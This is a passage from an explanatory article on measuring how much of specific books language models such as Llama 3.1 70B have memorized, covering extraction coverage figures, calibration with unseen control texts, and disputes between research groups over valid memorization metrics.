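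A stricter threshold reduces Llama 1 65B's coverage of *Harry Potter* from about a third of the book to less than a twentieth. The effect is smaller for Llama 3.1 70B. Even at the strictest threshold, 43% of the novel lies in passages that the model completes exactly at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens.

The choice of threshold makes little difference for *Sandman Slim*. Coverage of 0.43% would be less than two pages of a 400-page book, and those pages may not be part of the story. The researchers found that much of the text they could extract consisted of copyright notices, publishers' addresses, lists of page numbers, chapter listings and author biographies. Such text appears in many books and on many websites, which may explain why Pythia 12B, which has retained almost none of *Harry Potter*, does about as well on *Sandman Slim*.

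### Almost nothing, scattered passages, or most of the book

Cooper and colleagues describe three patterns. Most of the 200 books follow the first, in which no model reproduces more than a trace of the text. Their examples are David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, for which Llama 3.1 70B has coverage of 2.9% and 2.5%. The researchers could extract little from either beyond the copyright notice, which takes up a larger share of a short book, so these percentages are higher than the one for *Sandman Slim*.

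Toni Morrison's *Beloved* shows the second pattern, in which a model has memorized scattered passages. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces 12.5% of it. The seven largest models all reproduce text at the same two places, roughly 170,000 and 480,000 characters into the file, and both contain famous quotations that the researchers found in many places on the web. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces far more than those quotations, since 12.5% of a file this long is at least 60,000 characters, or around 10,000 words. Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (9.6%), Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (10.1%) and Albert Camus's *The Myth of Sisyphus* (24.9%) also fit this pattern.

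Partial coverage can also come from one long section. Llama 3.1 70B covers 14.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and has memorized much of one essay in it, "The Case for Reparations". *The Atlantic* published that essay in 2014, three years before the book came out, so high coverage of the essay is weak evidence that the model was trained on the book. The same model covers 0.9% of Coates's novel *The Water Dancer*. None of the 14 models reproduced any passage from his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

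In the third pattern, the largest models have memorized a substantial part of the book, and Llama 3.1 70B has memorized about half of it or more. The researchers' examples are *Harry Potter*, *1984* and *The Alchemist* (49.1%). Llama 3.1 70B has memorized more than 50% of 15 books, including *The Great Gatsby* (88.8%), *Pride and Prejudice* (84.2%), Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring* (79.8%), Joyce's *Ulysses* (76.1%) and Beckett's *Waiting for Godot* (71.2%). The researchers list nine of the 15 as still in copyright. The model has also memorized at least 48% of each of the seven public-domain books they tested.

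A few of these figures need care because the file is not quite the expected book. The lowest of the seven public-domain scores, 48.8%, is for a volume that contains both *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and its sequel, *Through the Looking-Glass*. The two stories are similar in length, so the model could have memorized almost all of one and little of the other. The study reports 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, but the file it lists is named *Fifty Shades Darker*, the title of the second book in the series. That figure probably should not be compared with the high scores for *Fifty Shades of Grey* on the missing-name test.

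Two other books allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of test. GPT-4 restored similar shares of the missing names in *The Fellowship of the Ring* (51%) and *The Hunger Games* (48%), but Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 79.8% for the first and only 14.2% for the second. The results may differ because a model can supply names without having retained the text, or because these are different models with different training. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same model to separate these explanations.

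### The same book in models of similar size

Six of the models have between 65 and 72 billion parameters, the number before the "B" in their names. Four are successive Llama models from Meta. The other two, DeepSeek V1 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, are from Chinese companies. These selected revised results, again at the 0.1% threshold, show how much models of similar size can differ.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
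|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
| John Stuart Mill, *On Liberty* | 73.1% | 49.7% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 73.6% | 71.8% | 85.3% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| *1984* | 67.3% | 71.2% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Ernest Hemingway, *The Old Man and the Sea* | 7.8% | 15.0% | 63.9% | 72.7% | 4.4% | 33.9% |
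| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 40.7% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 1.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *M. Butterfly* | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* is more than eight times Qwen's and nearly 13 times DeepSeek's. Someone who tested only DeepSeek would conclude that models barely retain the novel.

Within the Llama family, coverage generally rises with each generation. The biggest increase is between Llama 2 and Llama 3, where *The Alchemist* goes from 10.8% to 40.7% and *Ulysses* from 10.1% to 65.7%. The differences between Llama 1 and Llama 2 are smaller and less consistent. Coverage of *On Liberty* falls from 73.1% to 49.7%, and coverage of *The Great Gatsby* and *The Alchemist* falls slightly. From Llama 3 to 3.1, coverage usually rises by a few percentage points, though John Green's *The Fault in Our Stars*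 drops from 11.0% to 9.6%. All four models were trained on Books3, so adding or removing that collection cannot explain these changes.

Meta has confirmed much less about the rest of the Llama training data, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Cooper and colleagues conclude that both companies' models were trained on at least parts of some books in Books3. Qwen can reproduce text from 58% of *Harry Potter*, so it must have been trained on a great deal of the novel in some form. But that text could have come from a different collection or from copies on the web, and the researchers limit their claims to the passages they extracted.

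High coverage of one book also doesn't reliably predict high coverage of the next in the series. Qwen's coverage of the second *Harry Potter* novel is only 6.5%. DeepSeek's coverage falls from 12.0% to 2.1%, and Llama 1 65B's from 34.8% to 13.0%. Llama 3.1 70B is again the exception, with 94.9% for the second novel and 65% and 89% for the two later novels in the sample.

### Do larger models hold more?

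Larger models usually retain more. On random passages, the rate of successful extraction rises with size, both within a model family and across families. The difference can be very large for a single book. Extraction covers 2.6% of the first *Harry Potter* novel with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 96.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

*Pride and Prejudice* is an exception. Llama 3.1 8B covers 56.9% of it, compared with 27.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 33.4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, although both are more than eight times its size. Llama 3.1 70B covers still more, at 84.2%. Google's Gemma 2 27B also covers more of *Frankenstein* (49.2%) than the larger Qwen (35.3%) and DeepSeek (28.8%) models. Size therefore predicts coverage much better within one developer's family of models than between developers.

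Cooper and colleagues give *Sandman Slim* as another exception because, at the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covers 0.26% of it and Llama 3.1 70B only 0.12%. This example is less persuasive because the difference would be about half a page in a 400-page novel, and a copyright notice or a list of chapters could account for it.

The ranking of models changes from book to book, even among those of similar size. Qwen has lower coverage than Llama 2 70B on *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*, but higher coverage on *Harry Potter* and *On Liberty*. Its coverage of Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States* is 18.8%, slightly above even Llama 3 70B's 17.9%. Finding out how much of a particular book a model retained therefore requires testing that model on that book.

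### A whole novel from its opening words

Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model could write out the whole of the first *Harry Potter* novel, which high coverage does not guarantee. Given only the opening words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the 304-page book in one continuous text.

They compared the result with the Books3 copy word by word and got a similarity of 0.992, where 1 would mean identical texts. A comparison by whole sentences, which is more sensitive to small formatting differences, gave 0.934. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and spelling, and the model occasionally left out a one-line paragraph.

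Some of the differences are evidence of where the model learned the text. The Books3 copy has British spellings such as "Mummy", but the generated text has "Mommy". In the first chapter, the model also generated a line in which Hagrid says he will return a motorbike to Sirius. The researchers first thought the model had made this up, then found the line in editions printed before 2004. The publisher later changed it because it conflicted with the plot of the other novels, and the Books3 copy has the new wording.

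Llama 3.1 70B cannot have learned the old line from the Books3 copy. It could have learned that sentence from a fan site that lists mistakes in the novels, but the American spellings suggest that it was also trained on another edition. That would fit Cooper and colleagues' report that Meta also used books from LibGen. So even when a model can regenerate a whole novel and its developer is known to have used Books3, the text it retained may have come more from other copies than from Books3.

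The researchers call the *Harry Potter* result an extreme case. When they tried the same approach on "The Case for Reparations", starting from its first sentence, the model reproduced about 10,000 words almost exactly, or roughly the first 68% of the essay.

The full text of *Sandman Slim* was in the model's training data, but when the researchers gave the model the first paragraph, it wrote a different story, which eventually began to repeat itself. They found no text copied from the novel, even when they gave the model the first two pages. Yet the invented story used the name Sandman Slim, called its hero James Stark and mentioned another of the novel's characters, Mason Faim. According to the researchers, Kadrey never uses "James Stark" in the book, where the hero's full name is James Butler Hickok Stark. The model may well have learned the shorter name from reviews or summaries.

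### Popular books and newer models

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, also reconstructed a complete book, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, using the 70B versions of Llama 3. They started from the book's first 500 tokens, and the result was very similar to the original. This makes it more likely that the 48.8% coverage of the two-story *Alice* volume consists mainly of the first story. They also extracted large parts of several other books piece by piece, but had much less success with some titles.

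Ma and colleagues found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity. They suggest that popular books probably appear more often in the training data. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show how many copies the data contains. In Llama 3.1 70B, too, the most fully memorized books are nearly all famous, and most of the obscure titles score close to zero.

However, popularity is a poor predictor of how much of a given book the model has memorized. It has memorized only 5.7% of Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*, 2.1% of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* and 1.2% of Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, all huge bestsellers, and none of Isaac Asimov's *Fantastic Voyage*. By contrast, it has memorized 36.3% of Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* and 90.8% of *On Liberty*, which has surely sold fewer copies than *Twilight* in recent decades.

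Researchers have also studied whether books can be extracted from commercial chat models, as in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

The newest models in Cooper and colleagues' study date from 2024, and comparable book-by-book results for open-weight models released in 2026 are hard to find. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) covers many more models, 35 open-weight and 21 closed, but uses memorization to estimate their size. The researchers give each model between 4 and 24 tokens from a well-known text and measure how accurately it predicts the next token. They use no more than 24 because accuracy tends to level off beyond that length. This test can compare how well models have memorized famous texts, but it does not measure how much of a book a model has memorized. It is therefore unclear whether the sharp rise from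 Llama 2 to Llama 3 has continued in newer open-weight models.

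## How high must a probability be before it counts as memorization?

Language models can often predict text that was not in their training data. If a Wikipedia article begins "She was born in Springfield," the next word is probably "Illinois" or "Massachusetts", and a good model may also get the rest of the sentence right. So a researcher cannot call a reproduced passage memorized without knowing how often the same model reproduces comparable text it was not trained on.

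In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data. It did so exactly for 70.1% of them, and for 70.6% of 3,000 newer articles. The model was copying its input, so the high rate on the training articles is not evidence of memorization.

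The same thing can happen with a serious method. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a quotation as memorized if a researcher can find a prompt shorter than the quotation that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this rule, Cooper and colleagues found prompts that made Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. Passing this test therefore does not show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

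### The first controls for books

In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues checked their 0.1% threshold by testing Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, and by testing Llama on novels published in 2025. The only passages that reached 0.1% were famous quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices.

These controls are good evidence that the threshold is high enough to make a lucky prediction a poor explanation when a passage of a novel's own prose passes it. But they do not show whether the threshold is too high. The researchers chose 0.1% to be conservative and treated anything lower as zero. They suggested that a model producing a passage with a probability very close to zero might be like a monkey at a typewriter, which will type any text given enough time.

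The controls also don't give an error rate. Finding no false alarms in a few books shows that they are uncommon, but not whether to expect one in a thousand passages or one in a million. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* describes most earlier comparisons of this kind, including the research group's own, as informal sanity checks.

### Ranking a passage against unseen text

Cooper and colleagues turn such a check into a test with a known error rate by ranking the tested passage's probability among those of control passages. The controls must be absent from the training data, even as near copies, and must resemble the tested passage in source, format, length and anything else that could affect its probability. The researchers compute every probability in the same way.

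If there are *N* controls, the result for a passage is:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the passage}}{N + 1}$$

Suppose that a researcher has 19 controls, and that the three highest have probabilities of 2%, 0.3% and 0.05%. Three passages from a book might then give these results:

| Passage | Probability | Controls at least as high | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
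| A | 5% | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |
| B | 0.9% | 1 | 2/20 = 10% |
| C | 0.1% | 2 | 3/20 = 15% |

A researcher who accepts a false-alarm rate of 10% would count A and B as memorized but not C. This is the same as requiring a passage's probability to exceed, not just equal, the second-highest control's 0.3%.

If passage B was not in the training data, it is an unseen passage like the 19 controls, so it is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it lands in the top two is therefore 2 in 20. The researcher does not have to assume that the probabilities follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Statisticians call this a conformal test.

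The ranking also prevents tricks like asking the model to repeat its input from making a passage count as memorized. The controls then score as high as the training passages, so the threshold rises and no passage exceeds it.

### Why 5,000 controls cannot certify a tiny error rate

Passage A would get *p* = 5% even if the model were certain to reproduce it, because the formula always counts the passage itself. With *N* controls, *p* cannot fall below 1/(*N* + 1). For 5,000 controls, the minimum is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. Certifying an error rate of one in a million would require 999,999 controls.

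The certified error rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true error rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets, and above the 0.1% target for 44% of them.

Another limit, which matters more for whole books, is that the guarantee applies to each passage separately, so false alarms add up when a researcher tests many passages. A novel the length of *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 windows. At the lowest false-alarm rate that 5,000 controls can certify, about five windows would pass on average even if the model had never processed the book. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 passages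 to 0.1%.

A passage that does not clear the bar simply gets no verdict.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from 2024 entries. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 10 tokens, or the next 50.

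| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false-alarm rate, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |

On ten tokens, the false-alarm rate is about 24% of the success rate on training passages. A researcher who tested only training passages would attribute the whole 7.54% success rate to memorization. On 50 tokens, the model reproduced one of the 5,000 controls, but that control contained text from before the cutoff, so even 0.04% is too high.

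Very short matches are even weaker evidence of memorization. When the researchers asked the model to predict a single token, it was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones.

The effect of length is clearer with probabilities than with a yes-or-no match. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because so much unseen text scored nearly that high. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.0009%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of training passages above each threshold left 1.06% for the 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for the 50-token ones. The model reproduces short suffixes much more often, but the long ones give evidence of more memorization.

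The bar of 0.0009% is more than 100 times lower than the 0.1% used in the study of 200 books, and it was probably still too high. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and ten of these were among the highest-scoring. At the strictest level, where the single highest control sets the bar, removing the twelve raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such controls set the bar too high, so a researcher misses real memorization. Controls that are less predictable than the tested text set it too low and cause the opposite error.

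The comparison also helps to show whether larger models memorize more or are just better at predicting text in general. A larger model assigns higher probabilities to the controls too, so a passage needs a higher probability to count as memorized. With the cleaned controls, a false-alarm rate of 10% and sampling from the full vocabulary, the estimated share of memorized passages was 15.8% for the 7B version of OLMo 2, 19.8% for the 13B version and 23.2% for the 32B version. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, the estimate was 2.7% for the 7B version and 3.7% for both larger versions.

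### A later book by the same author

The rank test works for a random sample of passages, but an author usually wants to know about one book. Cooper and colleagues therefore paired four books from Books3 with books that the same authors published after December 2023, when the training data for Llama 3.1 ended. They computed the probability of every window in all eight books, using the sliding-window method from their earlier study.

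The highest-scoring window in the later book sets the threshold for the earlier one. The researchers first removed passages that the later book shares with older texts. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and contains lines from *The Hunger Games*. The researchers used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before they removed it. They then rounded the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten.

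These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage counts passages whose probability is above each book's own threshold, and the last column shows how much coverage remains when that threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Earlier book and later control | Bar | Coverage | With a bar 100,000 times higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* / *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>−21</sup> | 68.5% | 55.6% |
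| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* / *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>−27</sup> | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* / *The Message* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* / *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10<sup>−24</sup> | almost none | – |

These tiny thresholds are easier to understand per token. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> averages about 38% per token, and one with 10<sup>−27</sup> averages about 29%. So the most predictable 50 tokens of Brown's own prose in the new novel averaged at most 38% per token. If a passage in the old novel averages 60%, its total probability is about 10<sup>−11</sup>, which is about ten billion times higher than that of any passage of Brown's own prose in the new one.

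Because a language model produces fluent English, its probability for a passage should be compared with its probabilities for unseen English text. The monkey at the typewriter is a poor comparison. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, it would produce a given 50-token passage with a probability of about 10<sup>−225</sup>.

The matched thresholds give much higher estimates of how much the model retained than the 0.1% threshold, which gave 10.1% for *The Da Vinci Code* and 14.2% for *The Hunger Games*. They also rank *The Da Vinci Code* above *The Hunger Games*, even though Brown's novel has the stricter threshold. A ranking of books by coverage can therefore depend on the threshold.

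*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its windows scored above the threshold, and its probabilities were otherwise indistinguishable from those of Finder's later thriller. This suggests that the method does not find memorization in a book just because the book is old.

### How much one control book can prove

Each bar is only the highest score in one later book, so it has no guaranteed error rate. The rank test assumes that controls are drawn independently from a population, but neighbouring windows in a book share almost all their text, so thousands of windows from *The Secret of Secrets* are not thousands of independent controls. Another new novel by Brown might contain a more predictable paragraph, which would raise the bar by an unknown amount.

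The last column of the table shows that making the bar 100,000 times higher lowers coverage by only 12.9 percentage points for *The Da Vinci Code* and 2.9 for Coates's book, so the broad result does not depend on the exact bar. The researchers also applied the strictest of the four bars, 10<sup>−21</sup>, to every book. This is a million times higher than the original bar for *The Hunger Games*, and coverage of that book is then at most 46.4%. Only a very unusual control book would change the conclusion that the model retained much of these three books.

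The bars for one model cannot be reused for another. For the 8B version of Llama 3.1, the bar for Coates's book is 10<sup>−36</sup>, a trillion times lower than for the 70B version.

The researchers removed quoted text from the later books but left the earlier books untouched. Some of the coverage can therefore come from text that was also available elsewhere, such as "The Case for Reparations" in Coates's book, which limits what we can conclude from the coverage figures.

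Many books have no matched control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write new ones. The same is true of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Ulysses*, three of the books that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized most fully. Researchers can compare such books with new fiction by other writers, but they should say that the match is looser. The lack of a matched control hardly matters for these three novels, because the model gives most of their text a probability above 0.1%, far higher than any of the thresholds.

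### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A passage just above the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* counts as memorized by this standard, but a user would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of getting Llama to produce it once.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that meet two requirements. The passage must meet a threshold set with matched controls, and a fixed method must be able to produce it with high probability within a realistic number of attempts. In their example of 100,000 attempts per passage, a 95% chance of success requires a probability of at least about 0.003% per attempt.

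For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the two standards give very different figures:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Memorized | 68.5% | 51.5% |

Allowing edits lowers the second figure, even though every exact match is also a near match, because the search for near matches gives only a lower limit and misses many of the least likely passages.

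The 68.5% figure is closer to how much of the book the model retained, because it includes passages that affected the model's parameters but will not appear in its output. Even the 12.3% figure may overstate how much of the text users could obtain, because every attempt begins with 50 tokens of the real book.

### Do models complete text they never processed?

Two papers from 2025 raise a more basic objection to extraction as evidence: *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, and *How much do language models memorize?*, by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues. As Cooper and colleagues summarize the argument, extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete real text word for word even when that text was not in their training data. The two sides share an author, Percy Liang of Stanford, who worked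 on both Ken Ziyu Liu's paper and the 2026 reply.

Cooper and colleagues respond that both papers failed to remove near copies of training text from the sequences they treated as unseen. If a model was trained on a sentence that differs by only a comma, completing the altered version is still a sign of memory. They also argue that even if the examples were sound, the conclusion would be too strong, because the failure of one procedure does not discredit another that has been calibrated properly. If a model often completes unseen text under some procedure, the controls will show this and the threshold will rise.

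The Wikipedia results support parts of both positions. OLMo 2 completed 10 tokens of unseen text fairly often, so the objection holds for short passages. It completed 50 tokens for only one of the 5,000 controls, and that one contained older text, as we would expect if the reply is correct. One case is too few to show that near copies explain all the examples in the 2025 papers.

The reply also rests partly on counting near copies as part of the training data. Showing that a model was trained on a near copy does not establish that the developer used a particular e-book, so the warning in the 2025 papers still applies to that question. Even a calibrated test that can rule out lucky prediction cannot identify which file the model was trained on.

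### The dispute over five-word matches

The second dispute is about how to add up short matches across a whole book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Xinyue Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The study tested each model on 81 books, giving 243 book-model pairs.

Their measure counts a word of the book as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the model's output. They pool the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Their figures are therefore not comparable with coverage based on 50-token passages, despite the similar names.

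The study also contains much stronger evidence than five-word matches. The longest unbroken match from the three models was more than 460 words, and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced one of 2,680 words. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, each with several trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 13% of the matches over 150 words were in neither collection, even when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. Coverage also rose with a book's number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70), which would be surprising if most matches were coincidences.

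In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction but calls the coverage measure invalid. Cooper helped develop the 50-token coverage measure and wrote the note in September after people involved in or considering lawsuits asked about the study.

The main objection is that five words are too few. A model could easily write "two cups on the table" without having memorized any particular book, and the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The software also splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words. The pooled output for each book is about 100 times as long as the book, so there are many chances for coincidental matches. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, a single match covers all six places.

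Cooper points to 24 of the 243 pairs, for which the study reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no single output had a match longer than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to reproduce. Another objection is that the prompts may have given away some of the words the study counted as memorized. The study removed five-word phrases that appeared in both the prompt and the match, but a model could still have combined shorter phrases from the prompt.

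Cooper argues that the study should also have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. The study did include other controls, one of which Cooper quotes the researchers as describing as "near-zero extraction". GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that control. Cooper objects that the researchers cannot treat the same percentage as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

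The November 2026 version of the study reports two controls for coincidence that Cooper's note does not discuss. This version does not cite the note, so it is unclear whether the controls are meant as a reply.

| Comparison | Average coverage |
|---|---:|
| One book against an unrelated book | 0.90% |
| One book against model output for an unrelated book | 11.10% |
| Main results, first set of 30 books | 35.24% |
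| Main results, second set of 51 books | 48.54% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect memorization. The averages make it very unlikely that coincidence explains the main results as a whole, and a score of 85% is far higher than one would expect from the controls. But the second control also confirms that five-word matches produce many false alarms. Its average is 31% of the average for the first set of books and 23% of the average for the second. Its scores have a standard deviation of 4.41 points, so a score near 20% would not be very unusual for a book that the model was not reproducing.

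These controls do not fully answer Cooper's objection about the prompts. Prompts for an unrelated book reveal nothing about the book being scored, so the 11.10% includes ordinary coincidences but not words leaked by the prompt. Liu and colleagues measured how much each prompt overlapped with its passage and found that the overlap barely predicted the length of the longest match (all correlations were within 0.09 of zero). This is good evidence about the long matches, which Cooper does not dispute, but weaker evidence about the five-word ones. Testing new books with the same procedure would measure the error from both coincidences and leaked words.

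Until someone does that, the long matches are the study's most reliable result. The highest coverage scores probably reflect a lot of memorization, but nobody can yet say exactly how much, and scores around 20% are hard to interpret.

### Calibrating the missing-name test

A missing name is even shorter than five words, so one correct answer is almost no evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues list Chang and colleagues' 2023 paper among the studies that rely on short matches without a matched comparison. That criticism is fair for any single answer, but Chang and colleagues judged each book by 100 answers. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that short matches can support a valid claim when researchers pool them and calibrate the total against suitable controls.

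To do this, a researcher could use the matched-book method, choosing 100 passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and 100 from *The Secret of Secrets* so that Robert Langdon, the hero of both, is the right answer equally often in each set. The researcher would then run the missing-name test on a model whose training data ended before *The Secret of Secrets* came out, and compare the scores for the two books.

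Suppose the model restores 40 of 100 names in the older book and 15 of 100 in the newer one. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 37, so luck in the choice of passages is not a plausible explanation. If the scores were 8 and 3, the interval would run from about −1 to 11 points, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the model really does better on the older book. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 8% and 3% would require roughly 320 passages from each book. The method would therefore work best for the few books on which the model scores much higher than on others.

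It would have the same weakness as the matched thresholds, because one later book is not enough to establish an error rate. A researcher could use whole books as the controls in a rank test, but would need at least 99 new books to certify a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A clear difference would also not prove that the model was trained on the full novel. Comparing it with the later book corrects for good guessing and for familiarity with the series, but not for more than 20 years of reviews, summaries and quotations of the earlier book.

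Neither Chang and colleagues nor Jia and Nagaraj compared books in this way. Srivastava and colleagues came closer with nine books from 2024, but they used them as a general baseline for a different set of older books instead of comparing each with an earlier book by the same author. It is unclear whether anyone else has calibrated the missing-name test this way.

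## Why do the tests miss books that were in the training data?

A test with few false positives can still miss most of the books in a model's training data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most of the 14 models in Cooper and colleagues' study, and Meta had trained it on all of Books3. Yet its coverage was below 2% for 89 of the 100 books that they drew at random from the collection. Anyone who took such a low score as a sign that a book was not in the training data would have been wrong about all 89, and about *Sandman Slim*. They would have made more of these mistakes with most of the other models.

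Researchers set their thresholds high and accept some misses because, according to Cooper, the field usually considers a false claim of memorization far more harmful than a missed case. Their scoring rules also reject some text that a model has clearly retained. When Cooper and colleagues reviewed the failures in their near-verbatim study, they found continuations that followed the book closely but exceeded the limit of five edits because of punctuation and formatting. In a handful of other cases, the model continued with text from a different part of the same book, which the test counted as a failure because it compares the output only with the expected suffix.

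Looser rules would recover passages like these but would still miss some books. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, yet it looked like unseen text even at a threshold far below 0.1%. The test more likely misses a book like that because training left little detectable trace of it in the model.

### Copies on the web

The best-supported explanation is that the tests miss books whose text appears only a few times in the training data. Chang and colleagues could not count copies in GPT-4's training data, so they searched Google, Bing, C4 (a large, filtered collection of web pages) and the Pile instead. For each of their 571 novels, they took a string of ten words and punctuation marks from each of ten random passages and counted exact matches. The table shows the rank correlation between a book's average number of matches and GPT-4's score on the missing-name test.

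| Published | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| After 1928 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The older books are in the public domain, so anyone may post them in full. Google returned an average of 2,590 results per string for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*. Most books still in copyright have far fewer copies online. Even *The Hunger Games* averaged 92 results, and *A Game of Thrones* 41. Chang and colleagues give this smaller number of copies as part of the reason for the weaker correlations.

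The copyrighted strings turned up most often on archive.org (337 matches), Academia.edu (257) and Goodreads (234), followed by the student sites Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts. Chang and colleagues had picked the passages at random, so much ordinary prose from copyrighted novels must be online in short pieces. Flashcards and study guides are full of quotations from novels that teachers assign, so a novel that nobody assigns or reviews may have almost no quotations online.

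Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity leads to both its web copies and its high score. The correlations do not show that the copies caused the scores. A widely read book like *Moby-Dick* is in many libraries, may appear several times in large training collections, and is quoted in academic journals as well as on websites. The number of Google results may therefore roughly indicate how many copies exist in places that Google does not search.

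The relationship is much weaker in open models. For all 571 books together, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.21 to 0.28 for Mistral 7B and about 0.1 for OLMo 7B and Llama 2 7B, depending on which of the four sources of counts they used. Inaccurate counts are not the main problem. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, so the matches in the Pile come from its own training data, but the correlations with those matches were only 0.02 and 0.07 for the two sizes tested. The scores are so close to zero that there is little variation for even accurate counts to predict.

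### Adding a passage a known number of times

An experiment can separate the effect of the number of copies in the training data from the effect of a book's popularity. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages of about 1,000 characters from Project Gutenberg books into ordinary web text, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting the passages, they deleted web documents that contained matching text, so that the counts would be accurate.

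They then tried to tell the inserted passages from the excluded ones, using four methods based on the model's probabilities. The table gives the results for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens and passages from little-read books. Each figure is the chance that a random inserted passage ranks above a random excluded one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | Average probability per token | Best of the four methods |
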